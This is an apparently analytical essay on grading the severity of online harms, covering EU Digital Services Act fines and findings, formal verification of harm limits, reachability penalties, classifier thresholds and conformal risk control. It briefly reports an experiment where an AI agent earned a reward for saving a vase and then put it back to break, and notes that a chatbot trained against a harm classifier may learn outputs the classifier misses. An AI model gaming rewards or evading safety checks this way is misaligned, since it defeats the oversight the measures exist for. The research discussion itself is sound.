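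Two of the released figures appear to describe different groups. According to one expert report, nearly 9 million American minors exceed three and a half hours a day. According to another, 10 million users exceed six hours. The second figure seems to cover users of all ages worldwide, because TikTok's document places six hours at the 99th percentile, and 10 million is 1 per cent of a billion users. Chapman and Steinberg presume that the 10 million are also American minors, but the same group can't have more people above six hours than above three and a half.

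Chapman and Steinberg caution that the documents released so far mostly support the plaintiffs, and that the companies say they have not had a full chance to respond. Some of the data predate TikTok's newer safety features or cover only American users. The documents therefore can't prove that any grade in the 2025 EU assessments is wrong. But they show that the companies can measure how people use safeguards and what effect the safeguards have, so technical difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the lack of such evidence.

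### Did the Commission overrule any grades?

Jahangir (2026) reports that the Commission had issued three fines under the Act by July 2026. The €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned other duties, but the fines against the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress were about risk assessments. The Commission has since reached preliminary findings on TikTok and Meta, which the companies can still contest.

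| Company | Announced in 2026 | Status | Risk | Fault in the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | 28 May | Fine of €200 million | Illegal products | Likelihood seriously underestimated |
| AliExpress | 20 July | Fine of €550 million | Illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products | Extent of the problem underestimated |
| TikTok | 6 November | Preliminary | Repeated exposure to distressing videos | Effects of the feed's design inadequately assessed |
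| Meta | 3 December | Preliminary | Scam advertisements | Severity and probability not properly assessed |

The Temu decision comes closest to correcting a score. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. An independent organisation then bought products on Temu and tested them for the Commission. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to encounter illegal items.

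This overruled Temu's view of how probable the harm was, not how severe. The Commission did grade the severity of the toys' safety risks as "medium to high", but laboratories can test those physical dangers against legal limits.

The AliExpress decision also depended on how common a problem was. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the company for failing to assess and reduce the risks diligently. EU investigators found that AliExpress had underestimated the number of illegal offers by relying on one measure that covered only part of its moderation. X's use of enforcement totals to estimate probability has a similar weakness. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested substantial resources in assessing risks and protecting consumers.

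The TikTok case is closer to the non-physical harms that are hardest to grade. The more someone watches a certain type of video on TikTok, the more its "For You" feed recommends similar ones. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises the concern that endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. A moderator could reasonably grade each of these videos as harmless, because the danger comes from seeing hundreds of them in a row.

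As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how the feed's design creates or worsens this risk. The Commission did not need to decide whether the resulting distress was "moderate" or "high" to conclude that TikTok had failed to examine an important cause of it.

In February the Commission objected to TikTok features such as infinite scroll, which it thought could put users into "autopilot mode". A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

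Only the Meta case directly criticises an assessment of severity. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that people in the EU saw billions of times. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to suggest that public figures had profited from an investment. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess the severity or probability of this risk, and that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments.

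Even here, the Commission does not state which grade Meta should have chosen. It says the advertisements exposed users to "severe financial losses", but doesn't say how large a loss must be to count as severe. The billions of views also don't measure how many people lost money.

The Commission may have good reason to avoid setting grades itself. Article 34 requires a diligent assessment, so a company can break the law by relying on poor evidence, whatever grade it chose. Poor evidence is easier to prove than a wrong grade, such as a 3 that should have been a 4, especially when the company designed the scale. But a company might respond by adding documentation without changing the grade.

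Meta can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission would probably also have to explain in more detail what a proper severity assessment contains.

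## Which parts of a severity judgement could a machine check?

A platform can use a severity scale to set a limit on harm even if nobody knows how far apart the levels are. Suppose it requires that its moderation system never cause harm above level 3 on a five-level scale. A verifier would need to know which outcomes belong to levels 4 and 5, but not whether level 5 is twice or a hundred times as bad as level 4. If the platform renamed the levels 10, 20, 30, 400 and 9,000 and moved the limit to 30, the same systems would pass.

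A limit of "never" is usually too strict for a service with millions of users, but the limit can include a probability. For example, the chance that a reported image causes harm above level 3 might have to stay below 1 in 10,000. Checking this limit requires arithmetic only on the probability, because the order of the levels is enough to sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

A limit also gives the system a stopping point. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to have a maximum value, so that a system can satisfy it completely and gain nothing by going further. A system that had to minimise a total harm score could nearly always lower it a little more, for instance by removing thousands of harmless posts to catch one more bad one.

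### Limits and trade-offs

The platform still needs a rule that assigns a severity level to every outcome in the world model, such as "400 accounts viewed the photograph and at least one saved it". X's definition of high gravity, "high gravity of any harm", can't be used to assign a level to that outcome because it doesn't refer to anything in the model. Writing the rule formally would at least expose gaps, like the $50 billion loss that fits no level on MIT FutureTech's financial scale.

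The order of the severity levels is often not enough to choose between two systems that both meet the limit. If one filter lets through one level-3 case and another lets through 40 level-2 cases, someone has to decide how many level-2 cases are as bad as one level-3 case.

Engineers of self-driving cars have found a partial way around this problem. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes specifications made of ranked rules, each with its own measure of how badly a car breaks it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it breaks some rule more badly, it breaks a higher-ranked rule less badly. For example, if a car can avoid hitting an obstacle only by crossing a double white line, it crosses the line because the rule against collisions ranks higher, and it never has to calculate how many crossed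 lines equal one collision.

A platform could similarly rank threats to life above intimate images, and intimate images above spam. Under strict priority, however, preventing one more leaked photograph would justify any amount of additional spam, even a billion messages. The platform could instead give two rules the same rank and add up their violations with weights, which Censi and colleagues allow, but choosing the weights means deciding how much of one harm equals a given amount of the other.

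A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. Censi and colleagues see this as useful because it lets engineers decide details that the specification doesn't cover. That seems sensible when the detail is how close a car passes to a parked van. But if a platform left privacy and election harm unranked, its engineers would be making a political choice.

### Whether harm occurred and how much

Formal definitions of harm have the same division between order and distance. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a yes-or-no definition much like the one Dalrymple and colleagues offer as a starting point. It only compares the outcome with the default and with an alternative, so it needs an order of outcomes but not the distances between them. Richens, Beard and Thompson, who proposed a rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), point out that in simple cases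 the yes-or-no definition mostly amounts to checking whether someone's utility falls below a threshold.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures the amount of harm by subtracting utilities. If u is the utility of what happened, u′ is the utility under an alternative and d is the default utility, the harm relative to that alternative is min(d, u′) − u, or zero if the result is negative. The total harm is the largest of these values across all alternatives.

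Suppose someone assigns the woman in the photograph example a default utility of 0.8. Her utility is 0.3 after the platform takes two days to remove the picture, and would have been 0.6 if the platform had removed it within an hour. Compared with the faster removal, the delay caused 0.3 of harm. But if the platform could have blocked the upload, leaving her at 0.8, the harm is 0.5. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes and on utilities that nobody has measured.

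Two precise definitions can also give different answers about the same facts. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Eighty per cent of patients survive with either treatment, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

Richens, Beard and Thompson compare each treatment with no treatment. By their definition, Treatment 1 harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients, who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues consider all three options together and find that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. Both definitions explain why the doctors prefer Treatment 1, but a specification that limited harm to 12 per cent of patients would allow both treatments under the first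 definition and neither under the second.

Adding up harm across people requires further assumptions. Beckers and colleagues note that a simple sum treats one person's unit of harm as equal to another's. The sum also ignores who is harmed. Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, but most of us would object more to one of them if everyone it harmed belonged to the same disadvantaged group.

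### Counting how many people a harm reaches

Breadth is the easiest component to check, because a platform can count the people affected or estimate their number from a sample. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 randomly chosen images and find 12 intimate pictures posted without consent, a rate of 0.12 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.06 and 0.21 per cent. If users post 5 million images a month, roughly 3,000 to 10,500 of them are such pictures. This estimate is much more informative than X's "moderate number of users", and another team could test it by repeating the exercise.

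Rarer harms require larger samples. If reviewers check about 3,000 random images and find no cases of a harm, they can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 images. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, they would need to find no cases in about 300,000 images.

The count also depends on decisions that can't be made with statistics. Reviewers can't tell from a picture whether the person agreed to its publication, so they may have wrongly included some of the 12 cases and missed others. The platform must also decide whether to count pictures, people depicted or viewers. Once the platform has decided, a machine can apply that definition consistently.

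A platform could also limit breadth directly. For example, its software could stop showing any nude image from a new account after 100 views until someone has reviewed it. A verifier could prove, without modelling anyone's feelings, that the software enforces this cap. The proof wouldn't cover copies that viewers send through other services.

### Whether the earlier situation can be restored

Computer scientists have a natural way to express reversibility, which is to ask whether a system can get back to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this idea to discourage AI agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

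R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly restore in three steps has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the best available probability of ever getting back.

Krakovna and colleagues count steps, but a specification could use time and cost instead. If a shopping app wrongly charges a customer €40, the condition might be a probability of at least 99 per cent that she gets €40 back within 14 days at no cost to her. A model of the payment system contains all of these quantities, so a verifier could check the condition. A refund would also meet the UN test, which requires a situation at least equivalent to the earlier one.

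The photograph fails the same test, because the platform can't erase copies that viewers have saved on their phones.

A verifier would detect this only if the model included phones. In a model that covered only the platform's own servers, deleting the post would restore the earlier state, so the verifier could correctly prove that the harm was fully reversible. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where people's behaviour is too complicated to predict, they suggest listing what people might do and requiring the proof to hold for every possibility listed.

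For the photograph, this means assuming that any viewer may save a copy. Once anyone has viewed the picture, the platform can no longer prove that the harm is reversible. This suggests checking images before publication, which works for pictures that a victim has already flagged but not for new ones.

Plain reachability also fails to distinguish small irreversible harms from large ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent gets the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so the penalty gives it no reason to be careful after breaking the first.

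Their solution, relative reachability, averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach. Suppose a model records only how many of 1,000 people have seen the photograph. After one person has seen it, one of the 1,001 possible states can no longer be reached, so the penalty is about 0.001. After 400 people, the penalty is about 0.4. This is a clear improvement, but the measure gives every lost state equal weight, so a stranger who sees the photograph adds as much to the penalty as the woman's manager does.

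The choice of comparison also affects how an agent behaves. In one of the experiments, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise have broken. The agent was penalized for any difference from a world in which it had done nothing, so it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A moderation system with a similar penalty could take down a photograph, get credit for the removal and then restore the post. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only.

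### Measuring gravity

For a collision that a self-driving car can't avoid, Censi and colleagues measure the violation as the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This physical quantity is only a rough measure of injury, but reducing it usually reduces injury. Humiliation and lost privacy have no agreed equivalent.

Symptom questionnaires are probably the best candidates for a machine-checkable measure of psychological harm. The PHQ-9, which doctors use to screen for depression, has nine questions about how often someone has had symptoms such as hopelessness or poor sleep in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. Doctors often treat 10 or more as a sign of possible depression. A world model could include this total as a variable, and a specification could limit the chance that a system raises someone's score from below 10 to 15 or more.

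The score wouldn't show what caused the symptoms. The woman in the example has recently separated from her partner, which could also make her depressed. Suppose women whose pictures leaked after a separation average 14 on the PHQ-9, while otherwise similar separated women whose pictures didn't leak average 9. If the two groups are comparable, the leak raises the score by about 5 points on average, but that doesn't show how much of any one woman's score came from the leak.

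Randomised experiments would give better evidence. TikTok, for example, could have added a questionnaire to its tests of screen-time tools, but it would be unethical to run such experiments with intimate pictures. Records of past incidents are a weaker substitute. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 AI incidents involving children and records which failures and harms occur together, but it treats the link as an association, not proof of cause.

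A questionnaire also measures only what people notice and report. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) defines emotional harm to include effects that the person doesn't recognise as harmful. For example, someone whose chatbot has gradually replaced her friends may feel fine and score 3 on the PHQ-9. The replacement may still be harmful, but a verifier would have to overrule her own account to classify it that way, and it has no basis for doing so.

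Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can match people's intuitive judgements in normal conditions but stop matching them once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a platform could lower its users' average PHQ-9 score by helping distressed people, or by making the service so unpleasant for them that they leave.

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm more broadly than a clinical questionnaire would. They include any emotional or mental suffering or distress, even temporary frustration, because a definition that required a diagnosis would not reflect what users experience. Their definition would cover a woman who was humiliated for a month but never depressed. They call a system unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable, so a system that annoys someone isn't necessarily unsafe. The broad definition makes it easier to say that harm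 occurred, but assessors still have to grade how bad it was.

Their worked example is a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in safety engineering. The unwanted event, a chatbot producing toxic content, goes in the middle. Causes such as poor monitoring go on the left and consequences on the right, with safeguards in between. Adversarial testing might prevent the event, and usage limits might reduce its effects. The diagram helps engineers find a missing safeguard, but its consequences are labelled only "major" and "minor" psychological harm, with no rule for telling them apart.

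When the harm is to an election, there isn't even a patient to question. Researchers can survey voters' trust in the result, but trust may fall for good reasons, such as real fraud, and a system that kept trust high even then would itself do harm.

### Using a trained model as the harm test

If nobody can write down a rule for severity, a platform could train a model to imitate human grades. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. A moderation handbook that human reviewers apply by judgement is close to level 1, and the same handbook interpreted by a language model is level 2. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula whose difficult terms are defined by neural networks. The formula might require that fewer than 1 in 10,000 outcomes be "severe", where "severe" means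 whatever the network labels as severe.

A verifier could in principle prove that a system satisfies this formula, but the proof would cover only the network's labels, not the harm itself. If the man's caption gives the woman's workplace but contains no insults, and the network labels the post harmless, the post would also count as harmless in the proof.

As in OpenAI's search for users in distress, false alarms can easily outnumber correct alerts when severe harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million interactions are severe. The platform can change the classifier's threshold, but each setting has a cost:

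| Severe cases detected | False-alarm rate | Severe cases missed | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Moving from the middle row to the top one finds 40 more severe cases but adds about 40,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 per additional case. This is worthwhile if missing one severe case is worse than checking or wrongly removing 1,000 harmless posts, which can't be determined from the order of the severity levels.

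The detection rate depends on human labels. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* and similar work rely on people to code each harm, and people often code severity differently. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of alignment research, finds that researchers often adopt safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether they are valid or suit a different population. A classifier trained on American severity grades could reach 95 per cent in tests and still be poor at grading the harm an intimate photograph does to a woman in Egypt.

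Language models do better than older classifiers, but they have had particular trouble judging harm. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to judge the false disaster claims that their human raters had labelled. When its instructions included examples of human decisions, the model agreed with the majority of raters 91 per cent of the time on whether a claim was believable, but only 72 per cent of the time on whether it was harmful. It chose the right one of four combined severity categories 67 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.55), compared with 39 per cent for the best older classifier.

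Newer models may well do better, and the same test could measure by how much. Asking GPT-5.1 to explain its answers didn't improve its accuracy on the combined categories, which was 62 per cent either way. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a grade is right.

The classifier could also perform worse in use than in testing. If a platform trains a chatbot to avoid outputs that the classifier rates as severe, the chatbot may learn to produce harmful outputs that the classifier misses. Users who want to get abusive posts past a filter will look for the same gaps.

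### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that guarantees a classifier's average error rate will stay below a chosen limit. A platform collects labelled examples that it did not use for training. It then sets the classifier's threshold so that the error rate on these examples, plus a small allowance for sample size, is below the limit.

Suppose the platform wants to miss at most 5 per cent of severe cases and has 999 labelled ones. It picks a threshold at which the classifier misses k of them, where (k + 1) / 1,000 is at most 0.05, so k can be at most 49. The method guarantees that the chance of missing the next severe case is no more than 5 per cent, whatever kind of model the classifier is. With fewer than 19 labelled severe cases, the platform couldn't get this guarantee without flagging everything.

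The guarantee assumes that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones. That assumption fails if a new app lets people make a kind of fake nude that the labelled cases don't include. The method also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the type of error being controlled, which holds for missed cases but not for false alarms.

The 5 per cent limit is an average, so a classifier could miss 3 per cent of severe cases in English and 40 per cent in Maltese and still meet it. The platform could set a separate threshold for each language if it had enough examples. But the guarantee applies only to cases that people labelled severe, so the method will reproduce any mistakes in the labels.

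### Rules about the process

A machine can check whether people followed the rules for reaching a grade much more easily than it can check whether the grade is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying the behaviour of AI agents, describes tools that translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. "Someone must review every report within an hour" translates well, but "Reviewers must take the victim's distress seriously" doesn't, because nothing in the system's records corresponds to taking distress seriously.

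Three common rules show what a machine could check in a platform's records:

| Rule | What the records can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Two people grade each case separately | Two staff accounts entered grades without access to each other's | Whether both people overlooked the caption |
| Someone reviews a report within an hour | The times of the report and the first decision | Whether the reviewer thought about the case |
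| A different person decides each appeal | The appeal went to another reviewer | Whether the second decision was better |

Records can show afterwards whether a platform followed a rule, but no proof can guarantee in advance that enough reviewers will come to work during a sudden surge in reports. The platform could instead prove, for instance, that its software hides a reported intimate image after an hour if nobody has reviewed it. This safeguard would protect the woman in the example even when there are too few reviewers. It would also let people hide legitimate pictures by filing false reports, so the platform would need a quick appeal process.

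Rules like these can also change how people work. A reviewer with a one-hour deadline may rush difficult cases, and two raters who know that disagreement means extra work may both choose the middle grade. A machine could track how often raters agree and flag a drop, but this would miss cases where they agree on the wrong grade.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection to AI developers' safety frameworks. In its terms, safety depends on whether society can tolerate the risk from the whole system, while security means enforcing boundaries set by a policy's owner. By these definitions, most developers' frameworks provide security, and a developer can comply fully with its framework while its system remains unsafe. A one-hour review rule is also a boundary of this kind. It is worth having because reports are only useful if someone reviews them, but complying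 with it doesn't show that the remaining harm is acceptable.

### A judgement that others can trace

A useful middle option between checking the process and checking the grade is to record the reasons for a grade in enough detail for others to challenge it. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, built a toolkit that does this for risks to fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act. An assessor works through a decision tree in a web browser. She identifies the part of the platform that creates the risk, the people it affects and the right at stake, then considers whether the interference has a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect.

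She then grades the interference for severity, scope, duration and reversibility. The severity options range from "trivial" to "essence affected", meaning the core of the right is at stake. She grades financial losses and effects on well-being separately, and gives each its own reversibility grade. The report also separates the size of the risk from the strength of the evidence for it. This would have helped readers of X's assessments, who can't tell whether a 4 reflects a well-documented harm or a cautious guess.

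One of the test cases, which resembles the photograph example, concerns sexualised images made with AI without the consent of the person depicted. Sekwenz and colleagues had a Claude model play different assessors. On a five-point scale for discrimination, its scores were 2 as the platform's compliance team, 3 as the European Commission, 4 as an academic researcher and 5 as a campaign group.

These results are synthetic, and the researchers say they are not empirical evidence of how real institutions would grade the case. But they illustrate how a detailed record can reveal a disagreement that an overall grade of "high" would hide. The simulated compliance team rated financial loss as 4, while the independent auditor rated it as 2. Sekwenz and colleagues suspect that the compliance team counted the platform's losses instead of the victims'.

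A machine could verify that an assessor answered every question, followed a valid path through the tree and attached evidence where the toolkit asks for it, but not that discrimination deserved a 3 instead of a 5. Even if every simulated assessor had produced a complete record, they would still have disagreed. Sekwenz and colleagues accept that their toolkit can't replace legal, technical or other expertise, and that dividing a platform into parts may hide risks from how the parts interact.

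### The dispute over social harms

Dalrymple and colleagues think formal specifications are still worth pursuing even though harm is difficult to define. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a direct specification would need a very detailed model of the world. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a chatbot's beliefs.

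They suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them give different answers. They also suggest that developers could use conservative rules, which forbid everything harmful and some things that are harmless. For example, a platform might hide every reported nude picture until the uploader proves consent. That would protect the woman without measuring her distress, although much of the burden would fall on performers who publish their own pictures.

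Proponents' strongest argument for attempting formal verification is that outsiders can inspect and dispute a written specification. Most other approaches also need some definition of what a system should avoid, and a vague one is harder to challenge. The argument holds even if the proof fails. If X had needed to write its severity rule for a verifier, readers would have learned how many victims count as "moderate".

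Later work pays more attention to where specifications come from. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates validation, which means checking whether a specified property is desirable, from verification, which means checking whether a system has it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area, and includes balancing competing preferences among the problems of specification. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that translating people's intentions into conditions a machine can check is not yet a mature engineering discipline, and offers three worked specifications and a prototype to show how it might develop.

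Sceptics doubt that better specifications would solve the main problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety is a property of a whole system of people, institutions and technology, and that claims about a component mean little without its context of use. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* similarly assumes that harm arises from the combination of a model, its users and their circumstances. The same generated image could be a harmless joke between friends or a means of blackmail.

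This objection is convincing against a proof that covers only a classifier's labels, but weaker against the full proposal, because a world model is supposed to include the context. The model would then have to predict how co-workers, relatives and employers react to a photograph, which even Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect a model to do with full rigour. The two sides differ mainly on whether a rough model of society can support a useful guarantee.

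Fearnley and colleagues take a position in between. They would add psychological harm to safety engineering but leave out systemic harms, partly because engineers can't identify those by testing a model's outputs. They also worry that "safety" would come to cover every undesirable outcome. They quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares this to asking a workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and colleagues would treat those wider harms as questions of ethical AI, which includes safe AI.

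*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by contrast, argues that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that treating the field as a branch of safety engineering is a mistake. Work on privacy, bias and misinformation would then belong to the same field as work on catastrophic risks. The disagreement is partly about words, since Fearnley and colleagues also want someone to deal with systemic harms. But it matters in practice if regulators require only a safety assessment.

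Neither boundary matches what a machine can check. Fearnley and colleagues exclude economic harms from safety but include distress, even though a wrongful charge and its refund are among the easiest things to specify and the gravity of distress is among the hardest. Under their boundary, the woman's distress in the photograph example would count as a safety problem, but the loss of her job would not.
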